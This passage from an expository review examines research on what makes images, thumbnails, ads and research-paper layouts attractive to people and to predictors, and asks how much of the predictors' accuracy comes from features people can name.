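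Eden's *What makes a good YouTube thumbnail?* (2026) is an analysis by a company that sells tools for making thumbnails, so it needs some caution, but its design is useful. Eden compared 1,486 thumbnails from videos that got at least twice their channel's usual views with 1,474 from videos that did no better than usual. On scales from 0 to 100, average brightness was 40.9 for the successful videos and 40.5 for the others, contrast was 23.5 and 23.1, and saturation was 35.2 and 34.7.

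The contrast figures seem to conflict with the high rank that Hoiles and colleagues reported, possibly because they mixed videos from many channels. Their predictor could have used contrast as a sign of what kind of channel a video came from. Eden's comparison with each channel's usual views removes much of that information. The two sets of videos are also about a decade apart, so viewers or thumbnails may have changed.

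An effect can exist even when a correlation is near zero or two averages are similar. In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Modelling Unstructured Data in Marketing*, Tetzlaff (2025) reports an inverted-U relationship between visual variety (how much the images within an ad differ from one another) and effectiveness in more than 3,000 video ads, with moderate variety doing best. If saturation worked the same way, very dull and very vivid thumbnails would both do badly, and a rank correlation could miss the effect.

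### Letter size

There is little evidence on letter size. Azimi and colleagues counted the characters in an ad but did not measure their size. In an ad of fixed size, more characters usually means smaller letters, so their result is equally consistent with large letters attracting clicks and with people preferring short messages. Hoiles and colleagues counted capital letters in the video's title, not the lettering on the thumbnail.

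Eden counted words and capitals on the thumbnail itself. Of the successful thumbnails, 86.6% had text, compared with 83.2% of the others. The largest gap in its comparison of thumbnail text was for four to six words, which appeared on 30.6% of the successful thumbnails and 26.5% of the others. Eden made dozens of comparisons, so the largest gap probably overstates the real difference. vidIQ (2026), another company that studies YouTube, counted the words on 500 thumbnails, but all of them came from successful videos, so the counts can't show what distinguishes success from failure.

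The closest research measured attention, but people can look at an ad without wanting the product. In *Attention Capture and Transfer in Advertising* (2004), Pieters and Wedel analysed eye-tracking data from more than 3,600 consumers who looked at 1,363 print ads. Text attracted attention in direct proportion to its area, while pictures attracted attention regardless of their size. Text can cover a larger area because it has more words or because its letters are bigger, and more words take longer to read.

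None of these studies shows that a predictor relies on letter size or that letter size changes how many people click. A study could test both by setting the same words in two sizes, as on the invented film poster.

### A system that learns which images to test

A company with many possible pictures for an ad has to show them to find out which is best, but it loses clicks whenever it shows a weak one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The problem becomes harder when an image generator can produce an almost unlimited number of pictures.

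Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, built a system for that case and used it to make background landscapes for a company that sells outdoor activities. It uses active learning, which means that the system chooses the examples from which it will learn. It works as follows:

1. A network trained on 135,719 landscape pictures, reduced to maps of areas such as sky, trees, water and mountains, represents a picture's layout as 48 numbers. Another 256 numbers represent its style. Changing any of the 304 numbers changes the picture that the generator produces.
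2. One predictor estimates the probability that managers will accept a picture as suitable for the brand. A second estimates its click-through rate. Each keeps 128 versions of its weights and gives more importance to the versions that fit the results so far. Where the versions disagree, the system is uncertain.
3. For each version, the system searches for the picture that the version rates highest. Together, the 128 answers show where the best pictures might lie.
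4. The system then looks for the batch of pictures whose results would teach it most about where the best ones are. The company shows the batch, and the system updates both predictors and chooses again.
5. After nine rounds, the system draws the final pictures at random, taking more from the areas that are more likely to contain the best ones.

Step 4 requires a measure of learning. Daviet and Nishimura use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the system's beliefs before and after a result:

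information gain = Σ p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

If the best picture were equally likely to be a lake or a forest, a test that moved the odds to 90:10 would have a gain of 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. A test that left the odds at 50:50 would have a gain of zero. Because the result isn't available before the test, the system averages the gain over 128 simulated outcomes.

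These simulations assume each picture is shown 4,000 times. At a click-through rate of 0.65%, that gives about 26 clicks, and chance alone would often raise or lower the count by five, so one picture's result is weak evidence. The predictor can still learn from it because it pools results from pictures with similar numbers. It also fits a separate baseline for each round, so a busy holiday week does not make that week's pictures look better than they are.

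Daviet and Nishimura then tested the final pictures in a live Instagram campaign. The results come from *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a release from INFORMS, the professional association that publishes the journal.

| Source of the pictures | Average click-through rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Active-learning system | 0.98% | 0.26% |
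| AI system optimised only for aesthetics | 0.78% | 0.41% |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 0.31% |

The system's pictures received about 51% more clicks per showing than the designer's and 26% more than the aesthetics-only system's. The second comparison suggests that, as with Yahoo's thumbnails, predicting clicks requires more than measuring beauty.

Eighteen months later, the system had not been retrained, and its pictures had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. INFORMS presents this as confirmation that the learned signals last, but the advantage had shrunk to about 4%, which makes the confirmation weaker. The test can't show whether the advantage shrank because the predictor had gone out of date or because the new human designs were better.

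The online appendix describes the successful pictures with maps and examples but doesn't list named features. Nearby points on the maps represent pictures with similar numbers. The search for layouts settled on one region, while the search for styles stayed spread out. The pictures with the highest predicted click rates were mostly not the ones managers were most likely to accept, which shows why the system needed two predictors.

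The features in such maps are better described as unnamed than as uninterpretable, because no one has seriously tried to interpret them. A layout consists of areas of sky, water and trees, so a person could look at examples from the best region and try to describe what they share. Someone else could then sort new pictures by that description and check the result against the predictor's scores. Style would probably be harder to describe, since its 256 numbers have no labels and the search never settled on one area.

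### AI-generated ads and what makes them work

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated and human-made images on a much larger scale, using 4,633 ads from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. Within each comparison, the ads came from the same advertiser and campaign, started on the same day and led to the same page. On average, the two kinds of image had similar click-through rates.

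The researchers then had five people rate how AI-generated each image looked. An AI image that looked definitely human-made got about 33% more clicks per showing than a human-made image with the same rating. An AI image that looked definitely AI-made got about 21% fewer than a human-made image with the same rating. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for 18 visual features, including brightness, contrast, face size and whether the image contained text. However, they did not randomly assign how artificial the images looked, so some other property may explain part of the pattern.

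Images with stronger or warmer colours looked more AI-generated. Images with larger faces or higher scores from an aesthetic predictor looked more human-made, although the AI images scored higher on aesthetics than the human ones. Together, the 18 features and the image's true origin explained only about 12% of the differences in the ratings. Some of the rest is disagreement among raters, but people also seem to respond to an overall impression, which they describe as "looks like AI", that the software does not measure well.

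A second research group compared ads by human experts with ads that AI had either modified or made from scratch. NYU Stern, where one of the researchers works, reports that fully AI-generated ads raised click-through rates by up to 19% over the experts' ads. AI-modified ads brought no significant gain. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, people found the modified ads less realistic, while the fully generated ones were easier to take in at a glance and more emotionally engaging. People can understand these reasons, but many different changes could make a picture "easy to take in". Labeling an ad as AI-generated also reduced clicks, which shows that clicks depend on what people believe about an image as well as on its pixels.

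In *A3* (2026), Ji, Gao and colleagues criticised research on advertising images for mostly examining whether ads are effective, not why. They trained a language model on 30,000 ads labelled according to named rules on, for example, colour harmony, layout and the tone of the text. The model can explain in words why an ad follows or breaks these rules. But the labels record annotators' judgements, not clicks, so someone would still have to test whether following the rules brings more customers.

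### What a randomised test can establish

Each viewer in a randomised test sees a picture chosen by chance, so a large enough difference in clicks must come from the pictures. Random assignment removes the influence of subscribers, season and product, which make the correlational studies hard to interpret.

A test that compares two thumbnails does not identify which part of the picture mattered. If the winning thumbnail has a larger face, a redder background and fewer words, any of those differences could explain the result, and so could a combination, such as a red background that only works behind a large face. Separating them would require testing all eight combinations of the three features. Even then, the effects of face size and background would be hard to separate fully, because a larger face hides more of the background. Researchers can use a predictor to suggest which features to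 vary, as some have done with headlines, but they still need new tests to check the suggestions.

Small effects also take many viewers to detect. An advertiser needs to show each of two ads about 12,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click-through rates of 0.65% and 0.98%, at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 3.24% and 3.38%, it needs to show each ad about 256,000 times. A new picture may produce a difference like the first, but a slight change in colour is likely to produce one closer to the second, or smaller. This is one reason a company may know that a picture works without ever learning why.

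Exner and colleagues discuss a further complication in tests on advertising platforms. The platform's algorithm may show each ad to the people it predicts will respond, so two versions can end up with different audiences. The measured difference then combines the effect of the picture with the effect of the targeting. Exner and colleagues argue that this combined effect is the right one for an advertiser who will keep using the platform. A researcher who wants to know what people like needs to separate the two effects.

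An advertiser choosing between two finished pictures for next week's campaign usually doesn't need to know why one does better, because a test measures the outcome the advertiser cares about on roughly the audience the campaign will have. But a test that counts clicks doesn't measure sales. Among ads meant to produce purchases, Exner and colleagues found that AI images had no significant effect on the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Song and colleagues warn that a misleading thumbnail can attract clicks but disappoint viewers.

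An explanation of why a picture succeeded becomes more useful when conditions change. An advertiser who knows that a picture won because it showed snow will replace it in summer, whereas knowing only its score would mean waiting for clicks to fall or paying for another test.

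## Research papers judged by the look of their pages

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where volunteer reviewers read each submission and a committee accepts or rejects it. In computer vision, submissions have grown faster than the supply of competent reviewers, so some researchers asked, at first as a joke, whether a program could discard the weakest papers based on their layout alone. The program takes pictures of a paper's pages and predicts whether the paper was accepted.

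The joke was *Paper Gestalt*, written in 2010 under the name Carven von Bearnensquash. ("Gestalt" is German for overall form.) The author collected 1,196 papers from three computer vision conferences. Rejected papers were not public, so 665 papers from workshops, smaller meetings attached to the same conferences, stood in for them. The features were hand-made and low-level: colour histograms and the strength and direction of edges. A method called AdaBoost combined them into a weighted sum of simple tests:

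score = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

Each test h is 1 if a particular feature exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and training sets the test's weight, α. When the predictor rejected half of the workshop papers, it also rejected 15% of the conference papers.

The author remarked that equations improve a paper's look and then, as a joke, reprinted Maxwell's equations "purely for aesthetic purpose". The predictor gave the finished paper an 88.4% probability of being good, although it filled only five of the eight pages. There is no score for a version without the equations, so it is unclear whether they raised the score.

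### Huang's network

In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) repeated the exercise with a neural network. Papers counted as good if they appeared in the main programme of CVPR or ICCV, two leading computer vision conferences, and as bad if they appeared in one of the conferences' workshops. Huang trained the network on 4,640 good and 1,256 bad papers published from 2013 to 2017, then tested it on 978 good and 247 bad papers from CVPR 2018.

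Huang dropped papers of fewer than seven pages because some workshops had a lower page limit, which would have made the task trivial. Huang then arranged the first eight pages of each remaining paper in a grid, with a blank page if the eighth was missing, cut the header off the first page, and shrank the grid to 224 by 224 pixels. Each page was left with about 56 by 112 pixels, enough to show columns, figures and white space but far too few to read the text. The network, ResNet-18, was already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and retraining it took less than half an hour.

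The network classified 92% of the test papers correctly, but it would have scored 80% by calling every paper good. The better-known result comes from moving the threshold for rejection. At one setting the network rejected 50% of the bad papers and only 0.4% of the good ones, and at another it rejected 75% of the bad papers and 5% of the good ones. In this test set 0.4% is four papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%.

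### What the network seemed to use

Huang's heat maps for papers that the network rejected often highlighted the unfilled part of the last page. They also highlighted the top right corner of the first page, where many computer vision papers have a picture that sums up the idea but these papers had none. For papers that it accepted, the maps highlighted opening pictures, detailed tables, equations and rows of colourful images.

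Huang also trained two image generators. One learned from conference papers to produce new pages, which had a balanced mix of blurred figures, tables and equations. The other learned to make workshop papers look like conference papers. It added an opening picture, filled the last page and made the figures more colourful. Huang did not train either generator against the classifier, so their pages illustrate how the two kinds of paper differ but don't show which differences the classifier relies on.

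Heat maps don't settle what the network relies on either, but a student project came close to testing this directly. In *EE447 Project Final Report*, Qi (2020) retrained Huang's network and reworked one of the papers it ranked lowest. The paper moved from the worst 5% of the test set to the best 40%. Huang's own article had received a 97.4% probability of being bad, which Huang blamed on its incomplete pages. After what Qi called simple fixes, the retrained network gave it a probability of about 74%. Qi concluded that the model was easy to cheat. The results confirm that it relies on appearance, though they don't isolate the effect of any single change.

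### Workshop papers as stand-ins for rejected ones

The network learned to separate conference papers from workshop papers, which is a different task from separating good research from bad. Huang acknowledged that some workshop papers had also been accepted to the main conference and that others had never been submitted to it.

When Huang left the header in, the network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test papers, because it could identify the venue from the header. A shortcut like this would be much harder to notice if it raised accuracy only from 85% to 92%.

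Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *PaperScorer* that the workshop format alone, with its shorter papers and distinct headers, is enough to solve Huang's task. This is a little unfair, since Huang removed the headers and the shortest papers. But seven-page papers remained, each with a blank eighth page, and many of the heat maps highlighted blank space.

Huang's accuracy is another reason to think that the task was easier than predicting real decisions. In experiments where the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Konan and colleagues estimate from those experiments that even an ideal predictor would get only about 80% of decisions right on an equal mix of accepted and rejected papers. Huang's second setting, which rejects 75% of the bad papers and 5% of the good ones,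 would be right 85% of the time on such a mix. The 80% ceiling is a rough estimate from a different conference, but a predictor that beats it is probably detecting something other than what reviewers base their decisions on.

Konan and colleagues ran a stricter test on about 25,000 submissions to ICLR, a conference that publishes its rejected papers, after removing names, affiliations and other signs of the outcome. They also used about 83,000 papers from the preprint site arXiv, counting a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. Both sets were half accepted and half rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

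| Input to the predictor | Accuracy on ICLR papers | Accuracy on arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counts, such as length and references to figures | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Extracted text, without figures | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Images of the pages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| The whole paper shrunk into one image | 66.1% | Not tested |

Page images predict slightly better than text, and shrinking the pages into a single image lowers the score on ICLR by only about two points. An untrained version of the model could transcribe about 80% of the text from the separate pages but only about 30% from the single image. This fits the idea that a paper's overall look matters, but Konan and colleagues call it a conjecture because some of the text remained legible.

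The researchers had to leave out ICLR 2024. That year's accepted papers were available only in their final versions, which included the authors' names. Even after the researchers blanked out the names, the model did suspiciously well, apparently because the introduction started at a slightly different height on the page, a difference that anyone could measure but hardly any reader would notice.

In an earlier study, *A Joint Model for Multimodal Document Quality Assessment* (2019), Shen, Salehi and colleagues also found a weaker signal than Huang did. They trained a network on page images of arXiv papers. In artificial intelligence, where about 90% of the papers counted as rejected, the network was right 92.8% of the time. Calling every paper rejected would have been right 92.2% of the time, a difference of about one paper in the test set of 205. The gain was clearer in machine learning,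 at 79.3% against 67.9%.

### What the error rates mean for a conference

The number of good papers that a filter loses depends on how many good papers there are. Suppose that a conference receives 10,000 submissions and that a filter rejects a share f of the good ones and a share r of the bad ones. Then

share of rejections that are mistakes = (good × f) / (good × f + bad × r)

The invented examples below all set r to 50%. They use Huang's 0.4% and the 15% from *Paper Gestalt* for f.

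| Good and bad submissions | f | Good papers rejected | Bad papers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 and 7,500 | 0.4% | 10 | 3,750 | 0.3% |
| 2,500 and 7,500 | 15% | 375 | 3,750 | 9% |
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 0.4% | 32 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 8,000 and 2,000 | 15% | 1,200 | 1,000 | 55% |

The first row supports using such a filter, which saves reviewers 3,760 papers and rejects ten good ones. Huang similarly estimated that, among the 3,309 submissions to CVPR 2018, the network could spare reviewers more than 1,100 papers while rejecting four good ones. This estimate assumes that rejected submissions look like workshop papers.

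If they look more like accepted papers, the second row is closer to the truth, and 375 good papers go unread. The last row has the same error rates as the second but assumes that most submissions are good, as they were in Huang's test set. In that case, more than half of the rejections are wrong. Passing the filter is also weak evidence that a paper is good, since 60% of the 6,240 papers that pass in the first row are bad.

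The results are worse for real decisions than in the first row. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, Konan and colleagues found that their model's "accept" predictions were right 47% of the time and its "reject" predictions 82% of the time. The model was close to chance on papers with middling ratings, where a committee most needs help.

### Full pages as a sign of effort

Judging a paper by its appearance may be sensible, because a team that finishes its paper carefully may have been careful with its experiments too. A filled page, a clear opening picture and a complete table of results all take time.

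The evidence for this is mixed. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Papers with more tables and equations got higher scores for their contribution, but papers with fewer tables and figures got higher scores for technical novelty. Submitting early, which may be a sign of care, made little difference. The acceptance rate was 44% for papers that arrived at least a week before the deadline and about 43% for last-minute ones. These are all correlations, and papers with more tables may simply report more experiments.

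A polished look is also getting easier to produce. In *Do You Miss the Nights We Spent Crafting Figures?*, Zhao, Pang and Zhou (2026) had AI revise 371 figures from research papers, and 369 of the revisions passed checks for matching the original content. Another model rated the revised figures 0.43 points clearer on a five-point scale, though slightly less coherent in style. Human readers might rate them differently. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a figure's appearance how it was produced, so an attractive first page is now weak evidence that a paper took long hours of work.

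White space on a last page is a low-level feature that anyone can see and name, but it is a poor reason to reject a paper because filling the space would not improve the research. Telling an author that the last page was half empty would fully explain the decision without identifying any error in the work. Huang accepted that the classifier could reject good papers for a bad layout and let through bad papers that looked good, and thought it unlikely that any conference would use it.

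### When authors know the rule

*Paper Gestalt* predicted a "cat and mouse game" in which researchers would add mathematics and colourful figures to bad papers to beat the algorithm. In the second row of the invented conference's table, the filter rejects 3,750 bad papers and 375 good ones. Suppose researchers learn the rule and get half of those bad papers past the filter by filling the last page and adding an opening picture. If the layout of the good papers doesn't change, the filter still rejects all 375 of them but only 1,875 bad ones, and the share of rejected papers that are good rises from 9% to 17%. The committee could set a stricter threshold, but it would then lose more good papers. Reviewers would also have more padding to read.

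Layout has less effect on predictors that read the text, but they also respond to presentation. Konan and colleagues had an AI agent revise single sections of 30 borderline papers without changing the numerical results. The text model's estimated probability of acceptance rose by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the section. AI systems that write full reviews appear to be more sensitive to presentation. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) raised these systems' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 by changing presentation alone. Reframing a paper's argument raised scores more than tidying its tables.

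A cue can also stop predicting success even when no one is trying to game the predictor. Jung and colleagues found that up to 2023, ICLR papers did slightly better if they were easy to read and had somewhat longer sentences. In 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had become a common writing aid, papers with harder vocabulary and shorter sentences did better instead. A predictor trained on the earlier papers would have favoured the style that did worse from 2024.

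## Ratings of beauty for paintings and photographs

Researchers can avoid the influence of follower counts, posting times and page limits by asking people how beautiful a picture is or how much they like it. This makes it easier to measure how much of a predictor's accuracy comes from features that people can name. One way is to compare the accuracy of a predictor built only from named features with that of one built from a full embedding. The gap is an imperfect upper limit on what unnamed features contribute.

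### Thirteen features of a painting

*Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2020) tested how well a short list of features could predict how much people like art. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2021 under a new title. Seven people each rated 1,001 paintings on a four-point scale in the laboratory, and another 1,359 rated about 60 each online. The paintings included impressionist, cubist and abstract works.

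A program measured low-level features, such as average hue and brightness, for each painting as a whole and for its main areas. Thirteen people with some knowledge of art rated four high-level features: whether the painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, cold or hot, and negative or positive in emotional tone. Emotional tone is different from liking, since many people admire Munch's *The Scream* even though its tone is negative.

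The researchers then used lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. This left the four rated features and nine measured ones, including contrast in hue and brightness, blur, the size of the largest area, the proportions of the canvas and the presence of a person. The predicted rating is a weighted sum of these thirteen features, like the score in the film study by Ekinci and colleagues, and the weights can differ for each person.

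For all seven laboratory participants, the model's predictions correlated with ratings of paintings outside the training data far more strongly than expected by chance. This was true whether the weights came from the person's own ratings, from the other six participants or from the online group. The model also predicted preferences within a single genre, so its accuracy did not depend only on preferences between genres, such as impressionism over cubism. Dropping the four high-level features reduced its accuracy somewhat. A model with only low-level features also predicted 382 new people's ratings of 716 photographs. Weights learned from photographs worked for paintings, and vice versa.

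Among the online participants, 78% had weights that favoured concrete pictures, 15% leaned towards abstract art, and 7% strongly preferred dynamic images such as cubist ones. In Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, says that the method did not explain some preferences unique to an individual, which may depend on a painting's meaning or on past experience. People can often put such reasons into words, even though the model's features do not capture them. For example, someone may like a painting because it shows the village where they grew up, which a program that measures hue will not detect.

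### The same features in an object-recognition network

Iigaya and colleagues also looked for their features in VGG16, a 16-layer network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. They retrained only the last three layers, on average liking ratings. They then used a simple regression to try to recover each feature from the activity in each layer. They could recover all 23 features they tested, four rated and 19 measured, although nobody had trained the network on any of them. They could also recover the liking ratings from every layer, increasingly well in deeper layers.

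The results also show that people use the terms "low-level" and "high-level" loosely. As the researchers expected, average hue and saturation were easiest to recover from early layers, and concreteness from late ones. But the presence of a person, which they had listed as low-level, was easier to recover from later layers. Temperature behaved like a simple colour feature even though they had listed it as high-level, presumably because it depends on whether the palette is warm or cool.

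Recovering a feature from a network does not show that the network's score relies on it, as with the camera traces in CLIP embeddings. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, a follow-up with six people in a brain scanner, provides more useful evidence. The network predicted the participants' ratings about as accurately as the list of named features did. Because the network had far more information available, this suggests that the short list missed little of what such a network could use. However, the network is old by current standards, and the researchers note that more training might improve it.

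*Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* reports another model built on named features, with a high adjusted R² of 0.80 for liking of representational paintings, meaning those that depict recognisable things. Its nine predictors included colour warmth, edge density, horizontal symmetry, complexity, emotionality and meaningfulness. After controlling for the other predictors, meaningfulness accounted for only 1% of the variance and colour warmth for 6%. Much of the 80% therefore seems to come from overlapping features and can't be attributed to any one of them. Some of the names also do little to explain why viewers like a painting, since calling a painting meaningful may already be a way of expressing approval.

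### Learning a concept from examples

Embeddings predict beauty ratings better than most hand-made lists of features, but the numbers in an embedding aren't labeled with what they represent. In *From Concepts to Judgments*, Liu and Wagemans (2026) name directions within the embedding and base as much of the predicted rating as they can on those directions.

Finding a concept direction starts with two sets of pictures, one with a property such as vivid colour and one without it. CLIP turns each picture x into a list of 1,024 numbers, f(x). A linear support vector machine, which is a simple classifier, then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of lists. The concept direction, c, is also a list of 1,024 numbers. It is at right angles to the boundary and points towards the pictures with vivid colour. About 100 pictures in each set are enough, and someone who knows nothing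 about machine learning can choose them.

The next step measures how far a new picture lies along each concept direction:

pᵢ = f(x) · cᵢ / |cᵢ|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. |cᵢ|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in cᵢ. A picture with a high value of p for "vivid colour" resembles the vivid examples more than the dull ones, at least along this direction.

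The named part of the score is a weighted sum of these values:

named score = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

Training sets the weights so that this score is close to people's ratings, and a penalty keeps the weights small and pushes unhelpful ones to zero. Anyone can then see how much each concept adds to a picture's score.

Finally, Liu and Wagemans freeze the named score and train a second predictor on the residual, the part of each rating that the named score gets wrong. This residual predictor uses the whole embedding:

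full score = named score + r · f(x) + d

Here r is a list of 1,024 weights without names, and d is a constant.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of photographs, AADB and PARA, and two of art, LAPIS and BAID. The concepts for photographs were attributes chosen by the collections' creators, such as colour harmony, the rule of thirds and depth of field. The concepts for art were 26 styles, such as minimalism, and seven genres, such as flower painting. In the table, the explained variance is the square of the ordinary correlation that Liu and Wagemans report.

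| Collection | Named concepts | Rank correlation, named score | Rank correlation, full score | Variance, named score | Variance, full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADB | 11 | 0.697 | 0.745 | 49% | 56% |
| PARA | 9 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 69% | 81% |
| LAPIS | 33 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 64% | 66% |
| BAID | 33, learned from LAPIS | 0.380 | 0.502 | 12% | 23% |

They also tried the concepts from AADB and PARA on AVA, a collection of about 250,000 photographs, but report only that the full score remained competitive.

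### Reading the gap as a limit

On AADB, the named score explains 49% of the differences in ratings and the full score 56%. If this gap measured the contribution of unnamed features, that contribution would be at most seven percentage points, about an eighth of what the full score explains. The other seven-eighths would come from properties such as interesting content, emphasis on an object and pleasing colours, which have the largest weights. By the same reasoning, unnamed features would account for almost nothing on LAPIS and about half of what the full score explains on BAID.

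A gap that is small across a collection can be large for a single picture. Liu and Wagemans describe an AADB photograph that people rated 0.80 out of 1. The named score starts from a constant of 0.538, and the eleven concepts raise it to 0.673. Vivid colour, colour harmony and the rule of thirds are the most prominent concepts in the picture. The residual predictor adds another 0.119, bringing the score to 0.792. A photographer who asked why the picture scored well would get reasons only for the first increase of 0.135, although the second is nearly as large.

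### What a named direction may carry

The gap could be too small because a concept direction may capture more than the concept it is named after. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for vivid colour and one for fine grain. In the example pictures, vivid photographs also tend to be grainier, so the classifier learns the direction (2, 1). A picture with the embedding (1, 0) gets a "vivid colour" value of 0.4, while an equally vivid but grainier picture, (1, 1), gets 0.6. If the predictor gives "vivid colour" a positive weight, the second picture scores higher because of its grain, but the explanation attributes the difference to colour.

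AADB and PARA may well have this problem. For each attribute, Liu and Wagemans took the 100 pictures with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest. People who like a photograph may rate it higher on every attribute, so the top pictures for balance could just be good photographs, and all eleven directions could partly represent "good photograph". Any unnamed feature that good photographs share would then count as named. The classifier for "explicit" images on Reddit had a similar fault, since it predicted virality well but its labels often differed from people's judgments of which images were explicit.

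Some evidence suggests that the attribute names are accurate. Liu and Wagemans compared their weights on AADB with an earlier analysis of the same collection that used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features. In both analyses, content mattered most and object emphasis second, while symmetry, motion blur and repetition mattered least. But both use the same human marks for these attributes, so any tendency of the raters to give good pictures higher marks would affect both. Researchers could test the names further by editing only the colours of a picture and checking whether only the colour values change. They could also learn eleven directions from arbitrary groups of pictures. If those directions predicted ratings nearly as well, the attribute names would explain little of the model's accuracy.

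### What the residual may contain

The gap could also be too large, because the residual may contain concepts that people could name but that are missing from the list. The list for art has styles and genres but nothing about light, colour or composition. BAID's scores come from votes in monthly themed contests on an art website, so a nameable property such as "fits this month's theme" may explain part of its large gap. Liu and Wagemans kept the list short to make the explanations easy to follow, and acknowledge that this leaves some concepts out.

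The residual predictor uses the whole embedding, including the part that lies along the concept directions, so it can also correct the weights of the named concepts. The penalty on those weights makes them smaller than the best fit would require, and the residual predictor can make up the difference. Part of the gap may therefore come from extra weight on vivid colour. Researchers could prevent this by removing the part of the embedding that lies along the named directions before they train the residual predictor.

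The formulas show that the named score is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers, so adding the residual gives another weighted sum of the same numbers. Liu and Wagemans also fitted such a sum directly, without any concepts. As expected, it did about as well as the full score on AADB and PARA, but on BAID its correlation was 0.443, compared with 0.482 for the full score. Since both predictors have the same form and input, the difference must come from how the researchers fitted them. Measured against the direct fit, the gap on BAID is about eight percentage points of variance rather than twelve.

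The full score also leaves out some information that a predictor could use. The best model in the comparison, Charm, had a correlation of 0.767 on AADB, which corresponds to 59% of the variance. The named score is therefore about ten points below the best available predictor, not seven. Some of the extra variance may come from combinations of features. For example, a strong colour may help a simple composition and spoil a busy one. People could easily describe this effect, but a weighted sum of concepts can't represent it.

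So the gap on AADB sets an upper limit on the contribution of unnamed features only if each direction represents the concept it is named after and no better predictor would widen the gap. The gap measures what this list of concepts misses in this embedding. Researchers can try to name the remainder, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which represents an embedding as a few active units that people may be able to describe.

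The size of the gap also depends on the collection. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) found that the accuracy of both image statistics and network features varied widely across twelve collections of rated images. Concept weights also differed between collections. The abstract genre and expressionism were among the concepts with the lowest weights on LAPIS, while abstract expressionism had the highest weight on BAID. In *Projecting Beauty* (Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues, 2026), predictors trained on ratings of photographs gave inconsistent results for the parts of scanned historic buildings. The scores from a predictor trained on BAID had almost no correlation with people's ratings of photographs. These predictors seem to learn what a particular group of raters wanted from a particular kind of picture, so a single figure for how much of the beauty ratings named features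 explain is unlikely.

### Pictures and their captions

Another way to estimate what words leave out is to replace a picture with a description of it. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, used 900 varied images, each with a beauty rating averaged over at least 100 people. They trained only a weighted sum on top of existing networks, none of which had learned from beauty ratings. Their measure of accuracy is

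explainable variance explained = (correlation with the ratings)² / (reliability of the ratings)²

The division corrects for disagreement among raters, which no predictor of the average rating could account for. The correction is very small because, with so many raters, the reliability was 0.988.

Networks that had learned from images without labels or text explained 61% on average, and the best explained 75%. CLIP models, which also learn from text, explained 81% to 87%. Because CLIP had also learned from a different and very large collection, the researchers then compared networks of the same design trained on the same 15 million images. Among these networks, adding text to the training raised the figure by about seven percentage points. Training only to match images to text, without the purely visual task, brought no clear gain over training on images alone.

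The researchers then had a program write a caption for each image, and they predicted the ratings from an embedding of the caption.

| Input to the predictor | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| The image, through CLIP | 83% |
| Caption, simplest captioning system and language model | 39% |
| The same captions, reduced to word counts | 19% |
| Caption, best combination of captioning system and language model | 60% |

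Conwell and colleagues' result shows that beauty ratings depend on visual information that a short caption leaves out. They suggest that "the ineffable computations of feedforward perception" may be a sufficient basis for the experience of beauty. But the captioning programs were not designed to explain why a picture is beautiful. "A lake in front of mountains" describes both a dull snapshot and a superb photograph, and it omits the light, the colours and the reflection, all of which people can describe. The figure also rose from 39% to 60% with better captions and a better language model, and captions from 2026 would probably raise it further. The remaining 23 points are the gap between the picture and one sentence about it, and a fuller description by people could narrow that gap.

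Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) found in *The perceptual primacy of feeling* that vision networks, which have no bodies or emotions, predict most of the differences in how people feel about what they see. They take this as evidence that seeing contributes more to feelings than many psychological theories allow. It is weaker evidence about which process produces the feelings in people, because a network that can tell a sunset from a heap of rubbish has the information needed to predict that people will prefer the sunset, whatever their reason. A network without emotions can still have features that people can interpret. For example, concreteness and the presence of a person could both be recovered from VGG16, which had learned only to recognise objects.

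### What goes with a high rating from people and from AI

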